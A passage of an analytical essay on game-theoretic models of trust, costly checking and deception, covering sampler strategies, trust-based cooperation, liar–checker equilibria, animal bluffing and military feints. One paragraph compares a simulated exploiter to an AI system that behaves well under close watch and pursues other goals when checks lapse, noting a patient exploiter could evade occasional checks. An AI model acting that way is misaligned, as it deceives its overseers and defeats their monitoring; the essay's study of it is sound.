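The threshold k determines which mistakes a sampler makes. Suppose s = 0.6, r = 0.8, and reliable partners cooperate 90% of the time while unreliable ones cooperate 30% of the time. Trusting a reliable partner then gains 0.12 and trusting an unreliable one loses 0.36, the same one-to-three ratio as in the deal example. A sampler that sees two acts and requires both to be cooperative trusts 81% of reliable partners and 9% of unreliable ones. If it requires only one cooperative act, it trusts 99% of reliable partners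 and 51% of unreliable ones. This lenient rule earns more than the strict one only when fewer than an eighth of partners are unreliable.

McNamara and colleagues simulated how both traits evolve. Each individual plays both roles against many others, individuals that earn more leave more offspring, and offspring occasionally differ from their parents. The result depends on how many past acts a sampler can see.

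With **no observations (n = 0)**, trust collapses. Rejecters treat all partners alike, so p doesn't affect what a partner earns from them, but mutation always produces a few accepters. A partner earns 1 − p(1 − r) from an accepter, which is highest when p is 0. The most common type of partner therefore never cooperates, and first players do best to reject. Both players get s, although they could have had r.

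**One observation (n = 1).** Sampling now pays if partners differ enough. Let m be the average of p in the population and v its variance. A sampler trusts a partner of type p with probability p, so it earns on average

s(1 − m) + rm² + rv − c.

A rejecter earns s and an accepter earns rm. If all partners have the same p, then v is 0 and the sampler's payoff before subtracting c is a weighted average of s and rm. This average can't exceed the larger of the two, so the sampler would do better to avoid c by always accepting or always rejecting. Any differences the sampler observes between identical partners are due only to chance. But if partners differ in p, a cooperative act is more likely to come from a more cooperative partner, and this information adds rv to the sampler's payoff.

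The simulations fit this calculation. With s = 0.3, r = 0.6 and c = 0.005, McNamara and colleagues set the mutation rate of p at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At the two lower rates, first players gained nothing by sampling, and the most common partner never cooperated. At the highest rate, sampling was worthwhile and the most common level of cooperation rose. By the sampler's payoff formula, if partners' average p is 0.1, the standard deviation of p must be at least 0.22 for sampling to beat rejection at these payoffs. If the average is 0.5, the break-even level, a standard deviation of 0.09 is enough.

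With n = 1, mutation must keep supplying the variation, because selection pushes all partners towards a single level of trustworthiness. A partner earns s + (1 − s)p − (1 − r)p² from a sampler. At these payoffs, its earnings are highest at p = 0.875, where it cooperates enough to win trust most of the time and still profits from some defections. The payoff from accepters rises at a constant rate as p falls. Adding the two effects gives a curve with one peak, so partners gather around it. McNamara and colleagues found only single-peaked distributions in this case.

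With two or more observations (n ≥ 2), selection can split the partners into two groups, one that never cooperates and one that usually does. This split is stable in McNamara and colleagues' example for n = 2, with s = 0.56, r = 0.77 and c = 0.04. The first players are a mixture of accepters, rejecters and samplers, and most of the samplers demand two cooperative acts out of two.

The split arises because a partner that cooperates only occasionally rarely earns the trust of strict samplers. If it cooperates 10% of the time, it passes a two-out-of-two test only 1% of the time, but gives up a tenth of the advantage it could have gained over accepters by always defecting. It would do better to always defect. But a partner that is already fairly cooperative gains a lot of trust by cooperating a bit more. If all samplers were strict and there were about 0.9 accepters for each of them, the two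 best levels of p at these payoffs would be 0 and roughly 0.96, and everything in between would earn less. Lenient samplers, which overlook one defection, reduce the higher of these two levels.

Checking and variation therefore sustain each other in this model. The mixture of samplers and accepters keeps two kinds of partner in the population, and the difference between these partners makes sampling worthwhile. To make sure that mutation wasn't simply producing the samplers, McNamara and colleagues made accepters and rejecters less likely to have sampler offspring than offspring of each other's kind. Other assumptions about mutation gave the same general results.

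Some simulated populations never settled. When partners were mostly trustworthy, accepters spread, which made defection profitable and lowered trustworthiness. Rejecters then replaced the accepters, which left samplers with more influence over the partners, and trustworthiness recovered. McNamara and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of parameters for each of n = 2, 3 and 4. As n increased, a larger proportion of these sets gave a stable split or no stable outcome, so better information about partners did not make them more alike.

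### Limits and extensions of the model

The model makes checking easier than it often is in reality. Samplers see past acts without errors or faked histories. Each partner has an inherited p and can't behave better when watched, as a calculating liar would. A sampler can also see n acts by any partner, although in reality a partner that nobody trusts has no chance to build a record. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge this last simplification and argue that their conclusion holds for any costly way of learning about others, including gossip and reading faces. That seems right for the general argument but not for the numbers, since noisy information would weaken the sampler's test at the same cost. The population is also infinite, so a rare type never dies out by chance.

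Some later work supports the general argument in other games. Dingemanse and Wolf describe a formal model of the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a resource and each either fights or gives way. When individuals differ enough, animals benefit from watching how a rival has behaved before. Once some do so, the others benefit from being predictable, because an observer gives way to a known fighter and an animal that sometimes gives way loses part of this advantage. The population ends up with pure hawks, pure doves and individuals that respond to their rival's past behaviour. The same holds for all games of this form with two pure strategies.

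The threshold also matters when investors and trustees meet in groups. In the model of *Conditional investment strategy in evolutionary trust games with repeated group interactions* (2022), investors pay a standing cost to observe how trustworthy the trustees are, and invest only if the observed level meets a tolerance threshold. Trust and trustworthiness both became common at intermediate thresholds, but very low or very high thresholds failed to promote trust.

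Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, study agents that meet the same partner many times and lose some payoff whenever they check whether its last move was cooperative. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, so it has to check every round. A strategy they call trust-based cooperation starts the same way, but once it has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates each round and checks with a probability of 0.25. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, it makes about 15 checks instead of 50. If each check reduces its payoff by 0.25, it loses 3.7 in total, compared with 12.5 for tit-for-tat, in a game where mutual cooperation earns 1 per round before these losses.

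Perret and colleagues also included a strategy that exploits trust-based cooperation by cooperating until it is trusted and then always defecting. On average, it exploits its partner about four times, including the defection that exposes it. In a population of 100 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation was still the most successful strategy at intermediate checking costs, but agents that always defect became the most common at high costs. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) had already shown that trust-based strategies can outcompete tit-for-tat when checking is costly.

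Checking less often also helps when agents make mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players punish every accidental defection and can keep retaliating for many rounds, whereas an agent that checks one round in four overlooks most accidents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when 2–3% of moves were errors, but lowering the probability of checking from 0.25 to 0.04 reduced cooperation.

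Perret and colleagues compare their exploiter to an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch closely and pursues other goals once they watch less. They note that checking an AI agent can take a lot of resources, for example if it requires simulating the agent's code. The comparison needs care because the simulated exploiter defects as soon as it has earned trust and keeps defecting until it is caught. A more patient exploiter could wait until a single defection would bring a large gain, and occasional checks would then catch it too late. The model also fixes the trust threshold and checking rate, so the simulations do not show what rates would evolve against a more patient exploiter.

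### How people use costly checks

Experiments with people confirm that a few checks can support a lot of trust. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, randomly and anonymously paired investors with trustees over many rounds. When investors had no information about the trustee's past, investors trusted and trustees reciprocated only about a third of the time. When investors could pay a small amount to see the trustee's history, only about a quarter did so on average, but trust and reciprocity were both significantly higher.

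This resembles the result for samplers and accepters, since a minority that checks can make trust safer for everyone else, but the mechanism may differ. Trustees in the experiment did not know whether an investor had bought their history, so they had reason to behave well with everyone. The partners in the model of McNamara and colleagues can't reason this way, and trustworthiness spreads among them only through reproduction.

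People who stay with one partner seem to check most at the start. Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, ran a twelve-round trust game with 152 participants. When checking was free, trustors checked every act. When it cost a third of what they gained from rewarded trust, they checked about half of the acts, often in early rounds and only occasionally later, much as a trust-based cooperator does. They trusted no less than players who saw every act automatically, and their pairs earned no less in total, even after the cost of checking, but the trustees received a larger share.

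Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, studied when people stop checking. Each of 37 participants made 240 decisions about whether to keep €6 or invest it with a trustee, who received four times the amount and could return half or keep everything. Before deciding, a participant could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the trustee had reciprocated on an earlier occasion. In some conditions, each tile cost 5 cents. The trustees were computer-generated, and their probabilities of reciprocating ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

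Keeping the money earned €6 and a rewarded investment returned €12, so investing paid off on average if the trustee reciprocated more than half the time. Always investing also earned an average of €6 across the six kinds of trustee, while a participant who knew each trustee's probability of reciprocating would have averaged €7.80. That knowledge was worth €1.80, more than the €1.25 it cost to turn over all 25 tiles. Participants turned over fewer tiles when they had to pay, and more when a trustee's record was mixed.

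The formula for the value of checking also favours checking doubtful cases, but participants seem to have used a simpler rule. Their choices were best fitted by a model in which they sampled until their uncertainty about the trustee fell below a level they could tolerate. Models that weighed the cost of each further tile against its expected benefit fitted less well. Ma and colleagues found the same in a second study with 75 participants. The two approaches lead to similar behaviour in this game because a record of half good and half bad acts leaves people most uncertain and is also exactly at break-even. They would lead to different behaviour with the stakes of the deal example, where L is three times G. A sender whose recommendations have been good half the time is then clearly not worth trusting, but a receiver that wanted to be sure of the exact rate would keep checking unnecessarily.

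Participants also turned over fewer free tiles when they believed the trustee would learn how many they had looked at. The most common explanation was that a trustee who had been checked a lot would be less likely to reciprocate. If that is true, checking has a drawback besides its price, because it makes honest partners less willing to offer good deals. The experiment couldn't test this, since the computer-generated trustees did not react to being checked.

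## How liars and receivers change each other's numbers

The share of liars depends partly on how often receivers check signals. When receivers check often, senders no longer gain from lying and some of them stop. Once few senders lie, most checks find no lies, so receivers check less often and senders can gain from lying again.

### Where checking and lying balance

Suppose receivers in the deal example either trust a recommendation or pay c for a check that is never wrong. Each sender chooses whether to lie. A liar earns B more than an honest sender if the receiver trusts the recommendation, and K less if the receiver checks it.

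Receivers do equally well by trusting and by checking at the bottom of the range in which checking pays, where

q = c/L.

With c = 0.3 and L = 3, that is a share of 0.1. If receivers check a share x of recommendations, a lie earns (1 − x)B − xK more than honesty, so senders are indifferent when

x = B/(B + K).

With B = 1 and K = 4, receivers check a fifth of recommendations. This share and the share of liars form an equilibrium. Receivers earn 0.6 per deal on average whether they trust or check. If they could not check, every sender would do better by lying, and receivers would decline every deal and earn 0.

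The share of liars depends only on the receivers' payoffs, and the checking rate depends only on the senders' payoffs. A harsher penalty therefore reduces checking and leaves the amount of lying unchanged. If K rises from 4 to 9, receivers check a tenth of recommendations instead of a fifth. A tenth of senders still lie, so lies succeed in 9% of meetings instead of 8%. Making checks easier does reduce lying. If c falls to 0.15, the share of liars halves to 0.05 and the checking rate stays the same.

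This surprising result about penalties depends on receivers checking less when lying becomes riskier. If a regulator always inspected a fifth of all recommendations, any K above 4 would stop lying by making it unprofitable. With the imperfect check from the previous section, receivers are indifferent between checking and trusting at q = 0.16, so more senders lie in equilibrium. If a check costs more than 0.75, no receiver will check, so nothing deters lying.

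### Cycles around the balance point

Agents that copy whatever currently earns more may never settle at this equilibrium. When there are few liars and many checks, receivers check less, so lying becomes profitable and spreads. Receivers then start checking again, and lying declines. Biologists often describe such changes with the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Under this equation, the shares of liars and checkers in the checking model circle the equilibrium indefinitely. Because ln[q/(1 − q)] changes at a rate proportional to B − (B + K)x and returns to its starting value after each full cycle, x averages B/(B + K) over the cycle. By the same argument, q averages c/L. The results about penalties and easier checks therefore hold for long-run averages even if the population never settles.

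Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, studied similar cycles in a simpler game. A sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and the receiver believes or disbelieves the report. The sender wins if the receiver gets the wrong answer. Liars spread when more than half of receivers believe, and believers decline when more than half of senders lie, so the shares of liars and believers both cycle around 50%. They don't converge to 50%, and the size of the swings depends only on the starting shares.

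In a finite population, chance eventually ends the cycle. Vieira and Fontanari simulated senders and receivers who sometimes copied a more successful player in the same role, and every population ended with a single strategy in each role. The average time this took grew only in proportion to the population's size. The role with more at stake was more likely to lose, because larger payoff differences made its members switch strategies faster. They tended to settle on a single strategy first, which let the other role settle on whichever strategy exploited them.

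Such an outcome need not be an equilibrium. If all senders lie and all receivers believe them, a single disbeliever would do better, but receivers in this model change only by copying others, and no disbelievers are left to copy. Occasional experimentation would restart the cycle, as mutation does in some of the populations that McNamara and colleagues simulated.

### Bluffing in animal contests

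Honest and dishonest signallers can also settle into a stable mixture. The standard example is a contest game that the biologist Magnus Enquist introduced in 1985. Two animals want the same resource. Each is either strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. Each first shows one of two free signals, A or B, and then flees, attacks, or waits and attacks only if the other stays. Honest animals show A if they are strong and B if they are weak. A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A.

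Suppose half of the animals are weak, the resource is worth 10, and two weak animals that fight each lose 4. A strong animal attacks at once if it sees A, and a weak opponent then loses 8 even if it tries to flee. An honest weak animal flees from A and gets nothing, but it fights other honest weak animals and gains 5 − 4 = 1 on average. A bluffer gets 10 when it meets an honest weak animal. When two bluffers meet, both flee and each gets the resource half the time.

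A lone bluffer is attacked in half of its contests, losing 8 each time, and gains 10 in the rest, for an average of 1, while honest weak animals average 0.5. Bluffing therefore spreads, but as it does, bluffers meet fewer honest weak animals to chase away. Once a quarter of the weak animals bluff, bluffers and honest weak animals both average 0.375 and the mixture is stable. If bluffers lost more than 9 in each attack, they would do worse than honest weak animals even when bluffing was rare, and if they lost less than 5, every weak animal would bluff.

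Biologists have disagreed about whether such mixtures of honesty and cheating would evolve. Szalai and Számadó found many of them in simulations in 2009. In 2013, Helgesen and colleagues allowed every possible strategy, changed some payoffs to those in the worked example, and found none. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, varied the assumptions separately to find which caused the disagreement. Allowing the full set of strategies made little difference. The changed payoffs made cheating rarer but never eliminated it. The starting population and the range of costs mattered most. Populations that started with a random assortment of strategies usually evolved no signalling, while those that started with eight sensible strategies often evolved honest or dishonest signalling.

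Számadó argues that a random start is unrealistic because signals usually develop from behaviour that was already informative, such as the first movement of an attack. This seems reasonable, and it makes the 2013 result as much a problem for honest signalling as for bluffing. But the 3,000 combinations of costs that Számadó took from the 2009 study came from regions where signalling had evolved before, so they show that mixtures can survive the changes, not that mixtures are common. The evidence from nature is suggestive at best. Some birds sing quietly before they attack. In some species, less aggressive individuals overuse this threat and some aggressive ones underuse it. A stable mixture would explain this, but so would several other accounts.

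A mixture of honest and dishonest signals also needs enough honest ones to keep receivers responding. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, modelled plants that could warn their neighbours of an insect attack. False alarms could spread for a while, because they made competing plants waste resources on defence, but selection then favoured plants that ignored the warnings. Selection did not favour honest warnings either, because they helped the sender's competitors, so responding brought no lasting benefit. Fork-tailed drongos, by contrast, warn meerkats of real predators and occasionally call when there is none, to steal the food that fleeing meerkats leave behind. Scott and colleagues note that dishonest signals like these can last as long as they are rare enough for responding to remain worthwhile.

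### How cooperation can create a market for lies

Many agents cooperate only with partners that also cooperate. This protects them from open defectors, but it gives defectors a reason to pass as cooperators. McNally and Jackson (2013) modelled this in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* with three types of agent. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators, open defectors never help, and deceivers never help but hide it, which lowers their payoff by d.

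In their numerical example, receiving help is worth 1.5 and giving it costs 0.5, so two cooperators each earn 1 per round. Conditional cooperators make mistakes and help known defectors 20% of the time. If deceivers hide their defection with probability u, cooperators help them with probability 0.2 + 0.8u. A rare deceiver among cooperators therefore earns

1.5(0.2 + 0.8u) − d.

If d = 0.1, this is more than 1 when u is above two-thirds. Deceivers then replace the cooperators. Once nobody is left to deceive, open defectors replace the deceivers because they do not lose d, and cooperation is gone. If u is below two-thirds, deceivers cannot invade. Deception is therefore at most temporary when u is constant.

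Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, simulated agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma while exposed to false messages. Even a very small group of deceivers that later disappeared could tip a much larger population towards permanent defection. Whether the deceivers survived depended heavily on how much deceiving reduced their payoffs.

McNally and Jackson get a lasting mixture of cooperators and deceivers by assuming that cooperators become better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. In their simplest version, u equals 1 minus the share of deceivers. With d = 0.1, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Each type earns 0.35 per round, which is more than the 0.15 an open defector would get but far less than the 1 cooperators would earn among themselves. At d = 0.2, cooperators make up 68% of the population. Below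 d = 0.05, deceivers outperform cooperators at every mixture, take over, and then give way to open defectors. The improvement in detection has the same effect as the rise in checking in the earlier model, but here it is assumed and does not reduce what cooperators earn.

The model predicts more deception in species that cooperate in more ways. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species. They gave each species a point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to raise others' young, and compared the total with how often researchers had reported deception. They controlled for the relative size of the neocortex, the amount of research on each species and how closely the species were related. Reports of deception rose with the cooperation score; the slope was 0.96 (standard error 0.34) on a logarithmic scale for free-ranging animals. Neocortex size had no significant effect.

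This supports the prediction only weakly. Almost all the reports are anecdotes, and observers may have been more likely to see deception in species they considered clever or sociable. Animals that interact more also have more opportunities to deceive, whether or not conditional cooperation is the cause. McNally and Jackson call the comparison initial support rather than an authoritative test.

Interactions between neighbours can produce odder results. In *Costly hide and seek pays*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed the same three types on a square lattice, where each agent interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. Conditional cooperators could recognise open defectors but never deceivers. Cooperators displaced open defectors, open defectors displaced deceivers, and deceivers displaced cooperators, in waves that moved across the lattice. Raising the cost of deception at first increased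 the number of deceivers and eliminated the open defectors, which had been their main rivals. A higher cost reduced deception only after the open defectors were gone. At the milder of two temptations to defect, deceivers died out once the cost passed about 0.4. Better detection of open defectors did not always help cooperators, because deceivers could take the defectors' place.

### Who should punish the liars

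Liars can also do harm in groups that share a common resource. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) models such a group, with the resource standing for shared knowledge. Five agents at a time, from a population of 100, can each contribute 1 to a pool, which the model triples and divides equally among the participants. An agent can also stay out and earn 0.3. Open defectors take a share without contributing. Deceivers do the same but pretend to contribute, so the agents that punish defectors leave them alone. Interrogators give up some of their payoff to investigate apparent contributors and punish the deceivers they find.

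The model deducts more from a deceiver's payoff when there are more agents to fool and more interrogators. It deducts less when the deceiver is a skilled communicator and when trust is high. Trust is measured as the share of agents that are not open defectors, and its role in the model follows Levine's truth-default theory.

Sarkadi and colleagues compared two ways of punishing. Pool-punishers pay a fixed amount in advance for a common system of enforcement. After the game, peer-punishers pay for each defector they punish. Some versions of the model also had hybrid agents that punished defectors and interrogated possible deceivers. The table shows the average shares of all contributors (including those that punish) and of free-riders (defectors and deceivers) when agents always copied the more successful strategy. The remaining agents stayed out of the game.

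| Agents that enforce contributions | Deceivers possible? | Contributors | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool-punishers and peer-punishers | No | 99% | 0% |
| Pool-punishers and peer-punishers | Yes | 20% | 62% |
| Pool-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 19% | 59% |
| Peer-punishers and separate interrogators | Yes | 20% | 60% |
| Hybrids using pool punishment | Yes | 13% | 60% |
| Hybrids using peer punishment | Yes | 77% | 16% |

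The system had worked almost perfectly against open defection but failed against deception, and only the peer-punishing hybrids restored it. They needed strong imitation to do so, and when agents copied success less reliably, contributors reached only 28% and free-riders 49%.

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that decentralised, case-by-case enforcement works best, but the model's payoff formulas suggest a narrower reason for the result. Policing lowers the payoff of peer-punishing hybrids only when there are defectors to punish or agents to interrogate, and these hybrids never interrogate each other. Once they are common, they lose very little to policing, whereas pool-punishing hybrids always lose a fixed amount. Because the model assumes that peer-punishing hybrids don't interrogate each other, it also excludes an obvious trick, in which a deceiver poses as an interrogator.

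Unlike in the checking model, harsher penalties reduced the number of deceivers in every version with interrogators. This is probably partly because ordinary contributors pay a tax to the enforcers, so the enforcers' reward does not depend only on catching liars. But fewer deceivers did not always mean more contributors. Where separate agents handled interrogation and punishment, open defectors replaced the deceivers. When deceivers were as skilled as the model allowed, they took over even against the peer-punishing hybrids.

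### The Deceiver's Game

*The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) introduced a game with three strategies. Deceivers try to create false beliefs, truth-tellers are honest and check nothing, and investigators are honest and give up some payoff to verify what others tell them. Each agent's score is how much better or worse it does than its partner, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and two agents of the same type both score 0.

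Write B for the advantage that a successful deception gives, d for the cost of deceiving and c for the cost of investigating. A deceiver scores B − d against a truth-teller. A truth-teller scores c against an investigator, simply because the investigator has spent c. An investigator scores d − c against a deceiver. With B = 0.5, c = 0.25 and d = 0.4, the payoff matrix is:

| Score of: | Against a deceiver | Against a truth-teller | Against an investigator |
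|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 0 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Truth-teller | −0.10 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Investigator | +0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

Deceivers beat truth-tellers, truth-tellers beat investigators and investigators beat deceivers, as in rock-paper-scissors. This cycle requires d, the payoff lost by deceiving, to be between c and B. If d is 0.1, deceivers also beat investigators and take over, while if d is 0.6, deceivers lose to both other types.

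At d = 0.4, the three strategies are equally successful when half of the agents are deceivers, 30% are truth-tellers and 20% are investigators. In general, the share of deceivers at this point is c/B, much like c/L in the checking model. Deception again becomes less common when investigating reduces an agent's payoff by less. If deceiving reduces the payoff by more, within the range that produces the cycle, truth-tellers replace some of the investigators and the share of deceivers stays the same.

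A lie can be worthwhile to an agent that cares about doing better than others, even if the lie lowers its own payoff. Suppose the deceiver gains 0.3 from a lie and the victim loses 0.2, but carrying out the lie reduces the deceiver's payoff by 0.4. The deceiver ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had been honest, but 0.1 ahead of its victim. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) reports Sarkadi and Lewis's earlier finding that deception is evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, not just about their own payoffs.

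That conclusion cannot hold for deception in general. The mixtures of bluffers and honest animals, and of deceivers and conditional cooperators, are stable even though each agent's success depends on its own payoff. Success in the public-goods model also depends only on an agent's own payoff. In these models, lying raises the liar's payoff because somebody believes the lie and the liar gains more than it gives up to tell it. When success depends on relative payoffs, an agent can also benefit from lies that help it only by harming others.

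### Adding agents that never lie

An obvious remedy for deception is to add agents that are always honest. Song and colleagues tested this in the Deceiver's Game with 900 simulated agents on three kinds of network. In a square lattice, each agent has four neighbours. In a scale-free network, a few agents have very many connections and most have few. In a fully connected population, every agent interacts with every other. Agents add up their scores against all their partners and tend to copy a partner with a higher total. Once in 100,000 updates, an agent picks a strategy at random instead.

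Without intervention, all three populations cycled between the strategies. Song and colleagues then made some randomly chosen agents permanent truth-tellers or permanent investigators and measured how the remaining, adaptive agents behaved. Committed truth-tellers increased deception over a wide range of population shares, while committed investigators reduced it and increased truth-telling. The table shows the share of committed agents at which each effect was strongest, except in the scale-free network, where it shows the strongest effect at low shares. Results are averaged over 20 runs.

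| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Resulting deceivers among adaptive agents | Committed investigators | Resulting truth-tellers among adaptive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 13% | 85% | 29% | 66% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 89% | 1% | 74% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70% | 20% | 80% |

The scale-free network responded to a handful of agents. This may be because scores add up over all of an agent's connections, so a well-connected agent can score far higher than its neighbours and many others can copy it.

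Song and colleagues say committed truth-tellers do harm because deceivers can exploit them without retaliation. The payoff matrix suggests that they also do harm by making investigation a poor strategy. Once truth-tellers exceed 30% of a fully connected population, investigators do worse than deceivers because checking honest partners lowers their payoff too much. If permanently honest agents alone exceed that share, investigators die out and nothing restrains the deceivers. Committed investigators have the opposite effect. Once they exceed 20% of a fully connected population, too few partners believe a lie for deception to yield a net gain, and truth-telling wins.

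These two thresholds match the strongest effects in the fully connected simulations, but they also raise a doubt about the percentages. The matrix implies that every adaptive agent should end up deceiving when committed truth-tellers exceed 30% of the population, and telling the truth when committed investigators exceed 20%. The reported figures are instead 70% and 80%, exactly the shares of the population that remain after subtracting the committed agents. Song and colleagues describe these figures as shares of adaptive agents, but they may be shares of all agents.

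If so, one of the paper's main conclusions needs qualifying. Song and colleagues report that effects peak and then weaken as they add more committed agents, and advise designers to calibrate the number instead of maximising it. In the fully connected population, the effect might weaken after the peak only because fewer adaptive agents are left to count. That would not explain the result in the scale-free network, where the effect peaked at 1–2%, fell, and rose again at around 30%.

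Song and colleagues also simulated what they call an exposure penalty for deceivers that meet investigators. It shifted the cycle towards deceivers and investigators instead of promoting truth-telling. With d = 0.4 and c = 0.25, however, the formula reduces the deceiver's loss, from 0.15 to 0.09 when the penalty parameter is 0.4. The result is therefore not evidence that real penalties for exposed liars fail to promote truth-telling.

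All of these network results use relative payoffs, but the direction of the effects may not depend on them. In a fully connected population, the same dynamics arise when agents care only about their own payoffs, provided that a lie raises the liar's payoff by 0.5 and lowers the victim's by 0.5. If the 0.5 instead combines a gain of 0.3 for the liar and a loss of 0.2 for the victim, such agents would never give up 0.4 to deceive or 0.25 to investigate, and the cycle would disappear. This equivalence does not hold in the other two networks, where agents have different neighbours.

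The checking model, which uses own payoffs throughout, gives a milder version of the same effects. If half of all senders are permanently honest, a fifth of the remaining senders lie, because receivers check less until liars again make up a tenth of all senders. Receivers end up no better or worse off. The overall share of liars falls only when more than 90% of senders are permanently honest, even though all the other senders then lie. A small share of permanent checkers also makes no difference, because other receivers check less to compensate. With B = 1 and K = 4, lying stops once permanent checkers make up more than a fifth of receivers.

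## Reasoning about the sender's strategy, and being outreasoned

The receivers in the previous sections respond to how often senders lie. A receiver can also work out what a sender wants its message to achieve, and a sender can anticipate this reasoning. Whoever reasons better about the other has the advantage, and a receiver that reasons badly can lose more than one that believes what it hears.

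### A feint between enemies

In 1944, the Allies could invade France at Calais or in Normandy. They placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, the Germans concentrated on defending Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In this simplified account, Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, finds it puzzling that the Germans trusted a signal an enemy could easily fake. He also finds it puzzling that the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, where an undefended landing would have been worth more.

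The model in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) offers an answer to both puzzles. The table shows the Allies' gains, which equal the Germans' losses. The Allies' gain from attacking an undefended Calais, a, is greater than 1.

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a | 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

Before both sides act, the Allies send a free message that names a target. If everyone is fully rational and knows that everyone else is, this message is useless. The Germans would use any information in it to reduce the Allies' gain, so the Allies would do better to send a message with no information. The Germans therefore ignore the message, which means it deceives nobody, and both sides randomise. The Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), the Germans defend Normandy with the same probability, and the Allies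 gain a/(1 + a) on average. With a = 1.4, the probability is 0.42 and the gain is 0.58.

Crawford makes deception possible by drawing each side from a mixed population. Simple senders always attack Calais, because each expects its message to work and goes for the larger prize. The liars among them say "Normandy", and the truth-tellers say "Calais". Simple receivers are either believers, which defend the place the message names, or inverters, which defend the other place. Sophisticated players on both sides know the share of each type and choose the best response to the whole population, including each other. A sophisticated sender may also lie, but in this model "liars" means only the simple ones.

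### What sophistication is worth

Suppose that believers outnumber inverters. A sophisticated sender then wants to fool the believers, so it names one place and attacks the other. If it says "Normandy" and attacks Calais, it gains a from every believer but nothing from sophisticated receivers, which will be defending Calais. If it says "Calais" and attacks Normandy, it gains only 1 each time, but it gains this from sophisticated receivers as well. Feinting at Calais is better when

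r_b + r_s > a·r_b,

where r_b and r_s are the shares of believers and sophisticated receivers. If half of receivers are believers, 30% are sophisticated and a = 1.4, the feint at Calais earns 0.8 and the reverse earns 0.7. The Allies' choice of the smaller prize makes sense if enough of their opponents were guarding the larger one.

The sophisticated receivers know about the feint. Let s_l, s_t and s_s be the shares of liars, truth-tellers and sophisticated senders. A receiver that hears "Calais" may be facing a truth-teller or a feint. If it defends Normandy, it loses a·s_t on average to truth-tellers, and if it defends Calais, it loses s_s to feints. It should therefore defend Calais as long as s_s is less than a·s_t. A receiver that hears "Normandy" knows the sender is a liar and should also defend Calais. The receiver thus defends Calais whatever it hears, and accepts its losses to feints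 because guarding against them would expose it to a larger loss.

The next table shows the average losses when a = 1.4, 20% of senders are liars, 60% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated.

| Receiver | Loss to liars | Loss to truth-tellers | Loss to sophisticated senders | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | a·s_l = 0.28 | 0 | s_s = 0.20 | −0.48 |
| Inverter | 0 | a·s_t = 0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
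| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 | s_s = 0.20 | −0.20 |

A sophisticated receiver does better than a believer by a·s_l, because it doesn't lose to liars. It does better than an inverter by a·s_t − s_s, because it avoids the inverter's losses to truth-tellers but falls for feints. Its advantage over the better of the two simple rules is therefore

min(a·s_l, a·s_t − s_s),

which is min(0.28, 0.64) = 0.28 in this example.

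Like the value of checking, this advantage is largest when neither simple rule is clearly better. If the share of sophisticated senders stays at 20%, the advantage peaks at 0.46, when about 33% of senders are liars and 47% are truth-tellers. If 60% are liars and 20% are truth-tellers, it falls to 0.08, because inverting is then almost as good as sophistication.

The comparison leaves out another simple rule, which is to always defend Calais. A receiver that did this out of habit would also lose only 0.20, because the sophisticated receiver ignores the message too. A sophisticated receiver does better than a habitual one only if the population changes and the sophisticated receiver notices that always defending Calais is no longer the best response.

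Crawford thinks the feint at Calais is the more likely equilibrium. If believers outnumber inverters three to one and liars outnumber truth-tellers three to one, this equilibrium requires fewer than 58% of receivers to be believers and fewer than 26% of senders to be sophisticated. He considers these ranges plausible but does not estimate the shares from data.

When inverters outnumber believers, a sophisticated sender can deceive by telling the truth. Crawford illustrates this with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught, whereas a more trusting general would have taken the main road and escaped.

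### When sophisticated players are common on both sides

The advantage shrinks as sophisticated senders become more common. Suppose there are always three truth-tellers for every liar. At a = 1.4, the advantage is 0.35 when hardly any senders are sophisticated, 0.21 when 40% are, and zero when 51% are. At that point s_s equals a·s_t, so a receiver that hears "Calais" would lose as much to feints by defending Calais as to truth-tellers by defending Normandy.

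If sophisticated senders became still more common and kept feinting, sophisticated receivers would start defending Normandy when they heard "Calais". If enough receivers did this, sophisticated senders would do better to attack Calais. Neither side can stick to a predictable choice, so both randomise.

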